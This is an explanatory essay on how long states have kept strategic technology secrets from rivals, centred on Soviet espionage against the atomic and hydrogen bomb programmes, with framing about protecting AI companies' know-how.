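# How long states have kept strategic technology secrets from rivals, and how AI secrets differ

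## What it means to keep a technology secret, and how to measure it

Technological secrecy between states means withholding from a rival the knowledge needed to build something of military or economic importance, such as a bomb, an aircraft, a cipher or a chipmaking machine. The rival can try to steal that knowledge, buy it, copy a finished example or work it out alone. Governments disclosed advances in naval weapons quite freely for most of the nineteenth century, and routine secrecy about new arms dates only from around 1900. The best-known case is the atomic bomb, which the United States built during the Second World War and the Soviet Union matched with some help from spies.

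Historical cases of technology secrecy are drawing new interest because AI companies now hold secrets that states might want. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists a review of historical precedents among its open questions about protecting AI know-how. Comparisons so far have relied heavily on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) found 43 works that draw on that history for lessons about governing AI. But a single technology, however well documented, is a poor guide to how long secrets usually last.

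### Secrets and advantages

*Security Classification of Information*, a handbook for American officials on the Federation of American Scientists website, starts from the premise that the only sure ways to keep information secret are to tell no one or to kill everyone who knows it, as the pirate Captain Kidd is said to have done to the men who buried his treasure. Governments need people to use the information, so they settle for classifying it, which delays its disclosure.

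How long a state keeps a technology from a rival depends on whether one measures the secret or the advantage. The secret lasts until the rival knows what the state knows, and the advantage lasts until the rival can do what the state can do. These rarely happen on the same day. A rival may have complete drawings for a jet engine and still lack the alloys, machine tools and staff to build it. Or it may know nothing of the drawings but lose little, because its own engine is nearly ready.

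Stolen designs may be out of date or incomplete, and may not explain how to make a material or fit the parts together, according to Mauro Gilli, who studies military technology at ETH Zurich (interviewed in Gady 2019, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*). These gaps matter in a modern weapon because an impurity in a turbine blade or a slightly wrong cooling hole can wreck the whole machine. Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China has not Caught up yet* that growing complexity has made advanced weapons much harder to imitate, even for a state with access to the designs. If so, plans stolen in the 1940s were more useful to the thief than comparable plans would be today, and an average across the whole period would mislead. However, their evidence comes from two cases, the Anglo-German naval rivalry before the First World War and China's efforts to imitate American stealth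 fighters.

*The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017), a thesis for the US Air Force's school of strategy, compares radar, atomic weapons and stealth. It treats security as one influence on how long an advantage lasts, and scientific and industrial capacity as another. An advantage can therefore survive even a complete leak.

### Three measures

Three quantities keep these matters apart.

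- Time to disclosure is how long it takes before the rival first obtains the substance of the secret.
- Lead is the time between one state having a working technology and its rival having a comparable one.
- Time saved is how much later the rival would have succeeded without the stolen or bought material.

In a hypothetical case, one state finishes a new missile guidance system that its rival, working alone, would need ten years to match. A spy delivers the plans after three years, and the rival has a comparable system eight years after the original. The time to disclosure is three years, the lead is eight, and the time saved is two. The lead and the time saved add up to ten years, the lead the first state would have had without the leak.

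Time to disclosure can change without affecting the lead or the time saved. Suppose the spy had delivered the same plans after one year instead of three, but the rival's factories could not have used them any sooner. The lead would still have been eight years and the time saved two. Time saved can be zero, or negative if the stolen design is wrong and the rival wastes years on it.

Time to disclosure and the lead may have different starting dates. A spy inside a development programme can hand over a design before anyone has made it work, so that disclosure comes before the lead has begun. Terminology also varies. According to the FAS handbook, American classification officers often use "lead time" for the period during which an adversary lacks information about a weapon. That is close to time to disclosure, and a reader who mistakes it for the lead will wrongly conclude that the advantage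 ended when the secret got out.

### How secrets get out

A state can lose a technological secret in at least seven ways.

- An insider, meaning a person with authorised access, passes it on.
- Intruders copy it from the computers of a government, laboratory or contractor.
- The rival buys the technology, openly or through front companies, sometimes in breach of export controls, which are legal limits on selling sensitive goods or knowledge to listed countries.
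- Engineers take apart a finished example and work out how to make another, a practice known as reverse engineering.
- Scientists, officials or journalists publish the substance, on purpose or by accident.
- Use leaves traces, because anyone who observes a new weapon in action learns at least that it is possible.
- The rival reaches the same result by its own work, which is independent discovery.

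With independent discovery nothing has leaked and the time saved is zero, but the secret is gone all the same.

Once a government has used a technology in public, it can no longer hide that the technology works, and rivals know that money spent developing it will not be wasted. The Defense Science Board (1970), a panel that advises the Pentagon, argued that truly important discoveries, such as the fact that an atomic bomb can work, had never stayed secret. The Board thought secrecy best protects material close to production, meaning detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques.

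The Board also guessed, without a data set, that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average, and said nobody should count on more than one year for vital matters. There are better data for industry. The economist Edwin Mansfield collected information from 100 American firms and found that rivals generally learned of a decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months, and of the detailed workings of a new product or process within about a year. Firms do not vet their staff as weapons laboratories do, but they also seldom face a foreign intelligence service, so it is hard to say whether states would keep secrets for more or less time than firms. None of these figures measures how long the holder of a secret stayed ahead of its rivals.

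Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research during the Second World War, thought the pessimists were ignoring the facts. In a 1948 speech quoted in the FAS handbook, he cited the pulse detection of submarines, a technique the United States had spent years developing and had kept secret to good effect.

The number of people who have to know a secret may explain part of the disagreement. The handbook gives a model in which the probability of a leak to an adversary rises in proportion to that number. The risk that an outsider overhears a careless conversation seems to rise with the square of the number, because the number of conversations among colleagues grows faster than the number of colleagues. Doubling a workforce would double the risk from spies and roughly quadruple the risk from overheard conversations. Other factors include how many messages each person sends, how many copies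 exist and how likely an unauthorised reader is to pass one on. The model is rough, but it explains why security officers care so much about how many people know a secret.

### Tacit knowledge

Some of what a rival needs is tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by doing that documents do not fully convey. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) describes it as embodied in people rather than in "words, equations, or diagrams".

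The standard example is the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at ordinary air pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. Parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) visited the seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser. Nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, including internal reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had first visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or been joined by someone from one. One further British group built what looked to them like an exact copy, but could not get it to work and gave up.

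Part of the trouble was that the experts were not fully aware of what they knew. One laboratory was given equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, and it found the job impossible. Another laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both kinds of electrode worked perfectly well.

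Some of the scientists admitted to withholding information, both in print and from visitors, so not all of the missing knowledge was tacit. A spy could have obtained the withheld part by asking the right person or photographing the right notebook. The banister rail better illustrates tacit knowledge, since the laboratory that supplied the equations apparently had no idea that something so crude would work.

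A lack of tacit knowledge can cause long delays. Western physicists took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes this partly to skills that had not been passed on. However, Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, expects a weapons programme without such knowledge to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but probably not to stop. When the United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to all the written knowledge of the first, but their first two test devices fizzled. Inexperience was not the only cause, because they had also chosen unfamiliar designs and materials.

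The tacit share of a technology also changes over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, which at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built the skill into a machine that any laboratory can buy. A state that relies on its rival's inexperience therefore loses that protection over time, and loses it faster once the equipment is for sale.

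### Compartmentalisation and its cost

Compartmentalisation means giving each person only the part of a secret that their job requires. Fewer people then know the whole secret, and any one insider can give away less. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how the American atomic programme did this. Employees could have only the information they needed for their work, and they worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss other teams' work. Managers split up blueprints and spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers, so that no supplier could guess the purpose.

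Dividing secret work into compartments also kept colleagues from helping one another. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, barred staff at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory from discussing production schedules at other sites, although the laboratory needed them, according to a history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for technical information. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the bomb could have been built eighteen months earlier if two facts that belonged together had not been kept in separate compartments. His figure is weak evidence, because he had fought the policy for years and was estimating what would have happened without it. But the complaint was common. Edward Condon, another physicist, left Los Alamos after a month largely because of the policy, and even Groves's scientific adviser worried that the rules might be too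 strict.

If secrecy delays a state's own work by eighteen months without slowing its rival, the state's lead shrinks by eighteen months. The Defense Science Board thought this happened often enough to recommend classifying far less. It credited the American lead in microwave electronics and computing to the 1946 decision to release wartime research in those fields. That is the panel's judgement, and nobody can test what would have happened without the release.

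### Why the record is hard to read

Historians can count only the spies who were discovered. During the war, American investigators uncovered Soviet espionage at atomic laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, they did not discover the most useful espionage, at Los Alamos, until the late summer of 1945. Anyone who judged the programme's security in 1944 by its known cases would have missed the espionage at Los Alamos.

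A documented time to disclosure is therefore an upper limit, because an archive may reveal an earlier theft. If nobody ever finds a theft, it will look like independent discovery, and the estimate of the time it saved will be zero. The FAS handbook's model also has this weakness, because it estimates the risk from spies by counting the known ones, which gives at best a lower limit.

There is also a bias in the other direction. Histories leave out secrets that held and that states still guard, while spectacular thefts lead to trials and books. The published cases therefore probably include too many failures, and those failures probably happened earlier than they appear to have. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

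People who give accounts of a lost secret often have an interest in how serious the loss appears. A security service that wants a larger budget has reason to describe it as grave, and so does a prosecutor, while the officials who let it happen would rather call it minor. In the state that obtains the secret, intelligence officers may exaggerate what they supplied and engineers may play it down, since each group wants credit for the result. States also mislead one another about what they can do. A study of when governments should reveal secret weapons (The Republic of Agora, 2024) uses mathematical models partly because most states hide or exaggerate their military power, which leaves an uneven and often biased sample of historical cases.

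Time saved is hard to measure because it depends on how long the rival would have taken without the theft, which no one can observe. In the invented example, the eight years can be observed, at least once both systems are public, but the ten years are an estimate. Any error in that estimate changes the time saved by the same amount. If the rival would have needed nine years alone, the theft saved one year. If it would have needed twelve, the theft saved four. An uncertainty of three years, modest for a long programme, therefore leaves the time saved uncertain by a factor of four.

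Better archives can narrow the range, for instance by showing how far the rival's own scientists had got when the plans arrived, but they cannot eliminate it. Stolen material may change when a government starts a programme, which approaches it abandons and how much it is willing to spend, and no one can observe what the rival would have done without the plans.

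## The atomic bomb and the Soviet spies, 1941–1949

The atomic bomb is a natural test case for the three measures because historians have been able to read both American and Soviet papers on it since the 1990s. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. By then Soviet intelligence had been collecting secret papers on the bomb for eight years. The earliest papers arrived before the American government had committed to building one.

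### The wartime security system

The US Army put the bomb laboratory in the desert at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and built the plants that made the bomb's explosive material at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington. The sites were remote, but the project was enormous. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), it employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, or almost one American in a thousand, not counting several thousand soldiers. Working conditions were bad and people kept leaving, so about 500,000 worked on the project in total. Perhaps 6,000 to 10,000 of them were scientists.

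Few of the half million could have told a spy much. The vast majority did not know what the project was for, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, asked at his job interview what he would be working on and was told only that it was secret. So if the risk of a leak rises with the number of people who know a secret, the relevant number is in the thousands at most.

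Information still leaked from the bomb project. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* gives the counts from the project's official history. Counterintelligence agents handled over 1,500 cases in which classified information had reached someone unauthorised, along with about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 agents investigated several Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. An employee who broke the rules usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act.

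The 1,500 cases reflect how hard investigators looked as much as how badly people behaved. They are also weak evidence about spies, who have every reason not to talk carelessly. Four Soviet agents are now known to have worked at Los Alamos, and all of them stayed there until the war was over.

### Who passed what, and when

The earliest important document came from London. It was the MAUD report, which a committee of British physicists finished in July 1941. The report concluded that a bomb was feasible and would need only about ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Soviet intelligence had a summary by September or October. Ord names the source as John Cairncross, private secretary to a minister with access to secret files. David Holloway, who wrote the first comprehensive history of the Soviet bomb, also names Cairncross in the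 Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, instead credits the diplomat Donald Maclean. Cairncross and Maclean belonged to the same ring of Cambridge graduates.

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist, did the most damage. He joined the British programme in May 1941, began spying for the Soviet Union while still in Britain, and went to Los Alamos with a British mission in August 1944. There he worked on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by compressing the metal with conventional explosives. Carr, the laboratory's historian, writes in *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy* (2020) that Fuchs knew as much about the implosion bomb as anyone. Fuchs reported that plutonium atoms split spontaneously at a high rate, which would make a simpler design fizzle. Soviet physicists could not have measured this because they had no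 plutonium. He supplied a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945, a month before the test, and more information that autumn.

In October 1944, the month he turned nineteen, the physicist Theodore Hall gave Soviet intelligence an account of the implosion bomb and methods for purifying plutonium, according to Ord. But Ord's table of what the Soviets learned gives March 1945 as the date they first heard of implosion, so the timing is uncertain. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, knew much less physics but worked on the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that direct the blast inward. In September 1945 he passed on details of the lenses and of the device that starts the chain reaction.

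Historians confirmed a fourth Los Alamos spy only in 2019. Oscar Seborer was an army technician who worked on the bomb's firing circuits and helped prepare the first test. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, found him in FBI files on two brothers who were informants inside the American Communist Party. In 1955 a lawyer close to the party wrote Seborer's name on a slip of paper for one of the brothers, added that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", and then burned the slip. This is good evidence that Seborer spied, but it doesn't reliably show what he handed over. Carr points out that Seborer had only a limited view of the project, and rejects a newspaper claim that he probably knew more than the other three spies.

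George Koval, a Soviet spy who never worked at Los Alamos, was born in Iowa and moved to the Soviet Union with his parents in 1932. He trained there as a chemist and returned to the United States in 1940 as an officer of Soviet military intelligence, the GRU. The US Army drafted him and sent him to Oak Ridge in August 1944 to monitor radiation, a job that let him drive all over the complex. In June 1945 the Army moved him to a secret laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, which made polonium for the bomb's initiator. Koval reported on both places, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, which thinks Dayton may have been the more damaging posting. The nuclear historian Robert S. Norris, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*, calls his placement "just a lucky hit for the GRU".

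The famous spy code-named Perseus probably never existed. In the early 1990s, retired Soviet intelligence officers described him as an American physicist, and Ord still lists him as the source of 237 summaries of secret research papers in 1943. Klehr and Haynes conclude that Soviet and Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, who was then alive and unexposed. Somebody may well have supplied the summaries, but Perseus should not count as a fifth spy.

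### Why they did it, and why nobody noticed

According to the official history, project security rested largely on patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front. These did little to restrain people who thought helping the Soviet Union was right. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994) collects their explanations. Fuchs said he had believed the Western allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia fight to the death. Greenglass reasoned that Russia was an ally and that two powers with the bomb would balance each other. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada who handed over uranium samples, called the affair "extremely painful" and said he had done it for the safety of mankind.

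Money played little part in the spying. Fuchs's courier once offered him $1,500 and he refused. Nunn May accepted some dollars, which his contact pressed on him with a bottle of whiskey, but said he took them against his will. Both men gave these accounts after they had been caught and wanted to look principled, though the courier's account supports Fuchs's. Koval, by contrast, was a serving officer with a wife and family in the Soviet Union. His biographer Ann Hagedorn, interviewed for The Times of Israel's *'He was Red Army-trained and had full US security clearance'*, thinks he acted partly from communist idealism and partly to keep his family safe.

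The Soviet Union was also an ally at the time. American factories were sending it goods and industrial information under the Lend-Lease programme, and Soviet officials openly asked for uranium and received a deliberately impure sample. Ord recounts that stolen papers, which Soviet intelligence called "Super Lend-Lease", travelled through the same airfield as the legitimate cargo.

Counterintelligence agents had little to notice, because the spies got the material through their jobs and did not have to break into anything. Vetting also failed to stop people with something to hide. Koval told the army that his parents were dead and made up jobs to cover his years in the Soviet Union, and nobody checked closely enough to find out. Seborer's siblings were communists, but officials began to question his own clearance only in 1949, when he was working for the navy. Even then, they considered him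 a security risk because of his associates and did not suspect him of espionage.

The spies were exposed by evidence from the Soviet side or from one another. American codebreakers slowly read some of the Soviet cables of the 1940s, which identified Hall, though Soviet intelligence learned about the effort. British authorities arrested Fuchs in February 1950, about five months after the Soviet test. The subsequent arrest of his courier led the FBI to Greenglass. Koval had returned to Moscow in 1948, six years before the FBI began looking for him. Seborer sailed for Europe in July 1951, and the FBI first heard his family's name linked to espionage in late 1954, from its informant. Only two spies at Los Alamos were known until 1995, and only three until 2019, so the current count of four is best treated as a minimum.

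### How the Soviet programme used the material

The first stolen papers had no effect for about a year. When the MAUD summary arrived, the German army was advancing on Moscow, and a bomb that might be ready in two or three years was not a priority. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, also distrusted the papers because they seemed too good. *Stalin & the Bomb* (Carnegie Quarterly, 1995), an account of Holloway's history, quotes a KGB officer who recalled that Beria suspected the enemy of trying to lure the Soviet Union into spending huge sums on work that had no future.

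In September 1942 Stalin signed an order to study a uranium bomb, partly because of reports that the Germans were working on one. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge, saw the British material that autumn and recognised at once that very good physicists had written it. But the Soviet effort stayed small. According to Shamberg, Kurchatov's laboratory still had only 74 employees in April 1944, 25 of them scientists.

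Intelligence still changed what those few scientists did. Before the war, Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which the uranium was mixed uniformly with the moderator, the material that slows the neutrons down. They had worked out that such a reactor would need enriched uranium, which nobody could supply. In 1943 they learned that the British and Americans were working on reactors fuelled with natural uranium. This made them reconsider, and they almost immediately worked out for themselves that they should arrange lumps of uranium in a lattice. At about the same time, they learned that a reactor would make plutonium and that plutonium could fuel a bomb. Ord adds that an American journal had published a large clue to this in 1940, in an article on the neighbouring element neptunium, and that the Soviets looked it up only after their spies had told them why it mattered.

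Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his information came from. He proposed promising lines of research and raised ideas in meetings and seminars, and other physicists then did the work independently. Some of them assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. Kurchatov gained a reputation for wonderful scientific intuition, but Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that much of it came from the intelligence files.

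Secrecy within the Soviet programme therefore used up some of the time that espionage had saved, and so did distrust of the stolen material. Yulii Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, had access to some of this material, but he and his team rechecked everything in Fuchs's description because they could not be sure it was reliable, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. They were right to be careful, since a single false number could have wrecked the test.

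Beria did not trust his own scientists either. When they showed him a piece of plutonium, he asked how he could know that it was plutonium. The physicist Anatoly Alexandrov told him to feel how warm it was, and Beria replied that someone might have heated it. Alexandrov invited him to stay all night and see whether it cooled down. After the 1949 test, Beria sought out a Soviet physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 and asked him whether the two explosions had looked alike.

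This atmosphere helps explain why the first Soviet bomb copied the American plutonium design. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov were under pressure to build a bomb quickly and that copying was the way to do it. A rumor also spread that Beria had drawn up a list of the punishments each scientist would receive if the test failed. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but the scientists evidently found it easy to believe. Scientists who feared being shot had good reason to prefer a design that had already worked.

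### Uranium and plutonium set the pace

Even with a good description of the bomb, the Soviet Union was still far from building one. Ord divides the work into "insight", in which a few gifted people make sudden progress, and "grind", which takes money and labour. Los Alamos accounted for about 4% of the American programme's cost, while Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made material for the bomb, accounted for 60% and 20%. Spies could supply much of the insight, but the Soviet Union had to do the grind itself, after a war that had killed some 26 or 27 million of its people.

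The Soviet project's worst problem was getting uranium. The American plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes of it. In 1943 the Soviet government set a mine in Tajikistan a target of four tonnes of uranium salts a year, and in August 1945, according to Holloway, it did not know where the uranium for a bomb would come from. American and British officials were trying to keep the Soviet Union short of uranium. By the end of the war they controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, and American troops removed roughly 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area of Germany that was about to become part of the Soviet zone.

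In May 1945, Khariton and a colleague found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the German town of Neustadt. Kurchatov reckoned that it saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. This one lucky find may therefore have saved nearly as much time, at that stage, as all the spies together did by common estimates. The long-term supply of ore came from the Erzgebirge mountains in East Germany, where prospectors identified very large deposits in 1946. According to official Soviet figures, more than 600,000 people were involved in the atomic project in 1951, about half of them in prospecting or mining.

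Kurchatov started the experimental reactor in December 1946, four years after the first American one. A full-scale reactor for producing plutonium began work in June 1948, but problems forced engineers to shut it down temporarily. They separated the first plutonium metal only in mid-1949, according to the encyclopaedia article *Soviet atomic bomb project*, and the test followed in late August. By then Khariton's team had had Fuchs's description for about four years. They had needed some of that time to check it and make the explosive lenses, but no design could have produced an explosion until there was plutonium to put in it.

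The Soviet bomb project ran well behind its own schedule, although its speed astonished Washington. Kurchatov's original target was 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin that they would miss it. Enriching uranium went even worse, and the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway says that if it had been available earlier, the first Soviet bomb would have been the simpler uranium type, which does not need implosion.

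### What the Americans gave away themselves

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published the physicist Henry Smyth's official account of the bomb project. Groves had commissioned it because he expected the scientists to disperse and talk after the war. The report would make clear what they could discuss, and anyone who disclosed more could expect prosecution. Smyth later gave another reason, that statesmen and citizens had to understand how greatly the bomb would change world politics.

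The Smyth Report described how to separate uranium, build reactors and make plutonium, but it left out implosion. It would have been very useful to a country starting from nothing, but Ord thinks it was of relatively little use to the Soviets, who already knew most of it and valued it mainly as a check on their spies. He may slightly understate its value, since Kurchatov could not show the spies' papers to most of his staff, while anyone could read the published report.

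The most awkward disclosure was a sentence in the first version of the Smyth Report, which mentioned that some fission products can poison a reactor, meaning that they absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. Someone cut the sentence from the next edition. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the cut, and learned from it that the Americans considered the problem important. The Russian translation restored the sentence.

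Withholding research from publication had done similar damage earlier. In 1942 the young physicist Georgi Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing articles on fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.

The explosion over Hiroshima was the largest disclosure. Ord compares a government deciding whether to build an atomic bomb to a bidder in an auction where even the losers pay. Before Hiroshima, nobody knew what the winning bid would be or whether there was a prize. The explosion showed that there was a prize, since the bomb worked.

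A secret report in 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible led to no Soviet action for a year. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov were asking for about 400 more people for the laboratory. Hiroshima prompted a crash programme. On 20 August, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin set up a special committee under Beria and made the bomb the country's first priority. Yet he had already had the essential information. Soviet agents had even reported that the Americans would test a plutonium device on about 10 July, with an expected force of five kilotons of TNT. Hiroshima gave Stalin both proof that a bomb would work and the fright of seeing a rival use one, so it is hard to separate their effects.

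### The three measures

The lead is the easy one. From July 1945 to August 1949 is 49 months.

Time to disclosure depends on which secret one means. The intervals below come from the dates already given, together with Ord's dates for plutonium.

| Secret | Western date | Reached Soviet intelligence | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb needs only kilograms of uranium-235 | MAUD report, July 1941 | September or October 1941 | 2 to 3 months |
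| Plutonium can fuel a bomb | Isolated in early 1941 | March 1943 | About 2 years |
| The implosion design | First test, July 1945 | Between October 1944 and June 1945 | 1 to 9 months before the test |

The last line is negative because the Soviet Union had the design before the United States had a working bomb, though the United States still had a four-year lead.

Ord argues from these figures that even an AI developer as secure as Los Alamos should expect its key ideas to leak within about two months to two years. Rivals would then be only just behind, leaving almost no lead to use for safety work. He concedes that Soviet success may have depended on unusual conditions, such as the appeal of communism to scientists in the 1930s. A more basic difficulty is that the Soviet Union had the ideas within the time Ord describes and was still four years behind. Even Britain, whose scientists had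 worked at Los Alamos with permission, did not test a bomb until 1952. Ord's conclusion therefore holds only if a rival in AI could act on a stolen idea much faster than Kurchatov could.

### How much time the spies saved

Most estimates of the time the spies saved fall between one and two years. The historian Richard Rhodes, whose reasoning Ord reports, favours two. Without spies, Soviet scientists would have learned about the plutonium route from the Smyth Report in August 1945 instead of from stolen papers in March 1943. Learning about it 29 months earlier brought the 1949 bomb forward by less than 29 months, because Kurchatov had a tiny staff and almost no uranium in those years and could not have built a production reactor whatever he knew. But he could design one. He worked on his experimental reactor from 1943 and had a plan ready when the money arrived.

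Holloway's estimate is a little higher. According to Carnegie Quarterly, he thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which means spying saved 16 to 40 months, since the Soviet test was in August 1949. His argument rests on the quality of Soviet physics. Khariton and a colleague published work on chain reactions in 1939 and 1940, and in 1941 they calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235, the same figure the British reached that summer. Soviet scientists were skilled enough to make use of stolen papers, but they could also work without them, and they later developed the hydrogen bomb independently.

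Even if the Soviets had never heard of implosion, they could have built the simpler uranium bomb in 1951, when they had the enriched uranium for it. This suggests that the spies saved about two years, not five. The estimate is rough, because Fuchs had also worked on uranium enrichment and may have helped the Soviets with that too. Without the plutonium route, the Soviet government might also have put more into enrichment and finished sooner.

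The Soviet participants gave no agreed figure for how much espionage helped, and they argued fiercely over the credit. Khariton and Smirnov (1993), in *The Khariton version*, complained that former intelligence officers had exaggerated their own part, and denied that spies rather than physicists were responsible for the bomb. Mark Kramer, a Harvard historian of the Cold War quoted in The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, thinks espionage helped the scientists "a lot more than they were willing to acknowledge", mainly by keeping them from pursuing approaches that would not work. Kurchatov's secret reports are better evidence than either side's later claims because he wrote them before there was any credit to claim. He told the official supervising him that intelligence had let the project bypass many laborious stages, which sounds like a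 substantial saving, but he gave no figure.

On the American side, the Federation of American Scientists' 1994 newsletter repeats an estimate of about two years without saying who made it or how. American officials' forecasts of the Soviet test provide a different kind of figure. Shortly before the test, intelligence analysts thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. Colonel Raymond Franck of the US Air Force Academy, in his foreword to Shamberg's study, writes that American strategy in the late 1940s rested on an implicit assumption that the Soviets were about a decade from a usable bomb, and that the test came at least five years too early for the West.

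The Soviet test came nearly four years earlier than forecast partly because Americans had misjudged Soviet industry and uranium supplies, so the gap does not show how much time the spies saved. Groves thought that he had cornered most of the world's uranium, while prospectors were finding plenty in East Germany. Many soldiers and politicians considered the Soviets technically backward, although physicists who had met their Soviet colleagues before the war knew better. If the spies saved two years, the forecast would still have been wrong by nearly two years without them.

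## The hydrogen bomb, 1946–1967: a stolen design that was wrong

Klaus Fuchs also gave the Soviet Union American ideas for a hydrogen bomb. This weapon uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, and can be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb alone. The ideas turned out to be wrong, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb based on the right idea only three years after the United States did. Physicists and historians still argue about how it got that idea.

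### What Fuchs knew

In April 1946 the physicist Edward Teller chaired a secret conference at Los Alamos on the Super, the design his group had been pursuing since 1942. Fuchs attended, two months before he left the laboratory. In 1947 his Soviet contact asked him about "the tritium bomb". The wording surprised Fuchs and suggested to him that Moscow had another source, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In 1948 Fuchs handed over papers on the theory of the Super.

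Nobody at Los Alamos yet knew that the Super would not work. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and an assistant calculated that it would need far more tritium than Teller's group had assumed. Reactors could make tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, only by making less plutonium for atomic bombs. That summer Ulam and Enrico Fermi found that the fusion reaction would probably die out even if someone managed to start it.

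Hans Bethe, who had run the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, told American officials in *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (1952) that every important point of the 1946 programme had been wrong. If the Soviets had started from what Fuchs told them, he wrote, "it must have led to the same failure". In a covering letter he added that Americans could only be happy about that, since the Soviets would have wasted a lot of effort.

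Bethe, who had opposed building the hydrogen bomb, wrote the memorandum to argue a case after Teller had told the Secretary of State that the Soviets probably knew nearly as much as the Americans. Teller replied in August 1952 that the later breakthrough was only a slight modification of ideas from 1946, and pointed out that Fuchs had been at the conference and Bethe had not. Teller's claim about the breakthrough had some basis, because Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had included a version of the later idea, in a minor role, in a secret patent application in 1946. But *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues* (Wellerstein, 2019) reports that modern scholars agree their proposal did not contribute materially to either country's bomb.

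### What the Soviet designers did with it

Soviet documents released in the 1990s mostly support Bethe's account. A group under the physicist Yakov Zeldovich worked on its own version of the Super, called the Tube. German Goncharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb of 1955, says in *The Race Accelerates* that the designers thought the one promising element in Fuchs's papers was more complicated than they needed, kept it as a backup and never analysed it. The designers did not give up on the Tube until December 1953, more than three years after Ulam and Fermi's calculations.

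Gorelik (2020) observes in *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* that after Fuchs's arrest, the simplest secret of the hydrogen bomb was that the Super would not work. A spy at Los Alamos in 1950 could have told the Soviets this in one sentence and spared Zeldovich's group years of work, but apparently nobody did.

But the false secret also helped the Soviet program. The papers of 1948 prompted the Soviet government to enlist a second group of physicists, under Igor Tamm, to help with calculations for the Tube. Andrei Sakharov, a member of that group, decided within two months that the Tube was unpromising and invented a different design, the Layer Cake. The Soviet Union tested it on 12 August 1953, with a yield of about 400 kilotons. So Fuchs's hydrogen bomb papers may have delayed the Soviet Union through Zeldovich's group but saved it time through Tamm's.

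Soviet secrecy may also have delayed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In March 1949 Beria refused to let Tamm see the intelligence material, to avoid drawing "unnecessary persons" to it. Gorelik thinks this was lucky for humanity, because Sakharov was by then better prepared than Teller to see the value of Fuchs's neglected idea. This is speculative, and Goncharov's account weakens it. Beria had the papers sent for Tamm to study a year later, and Soviet physicists still took another four years to find the right approach.

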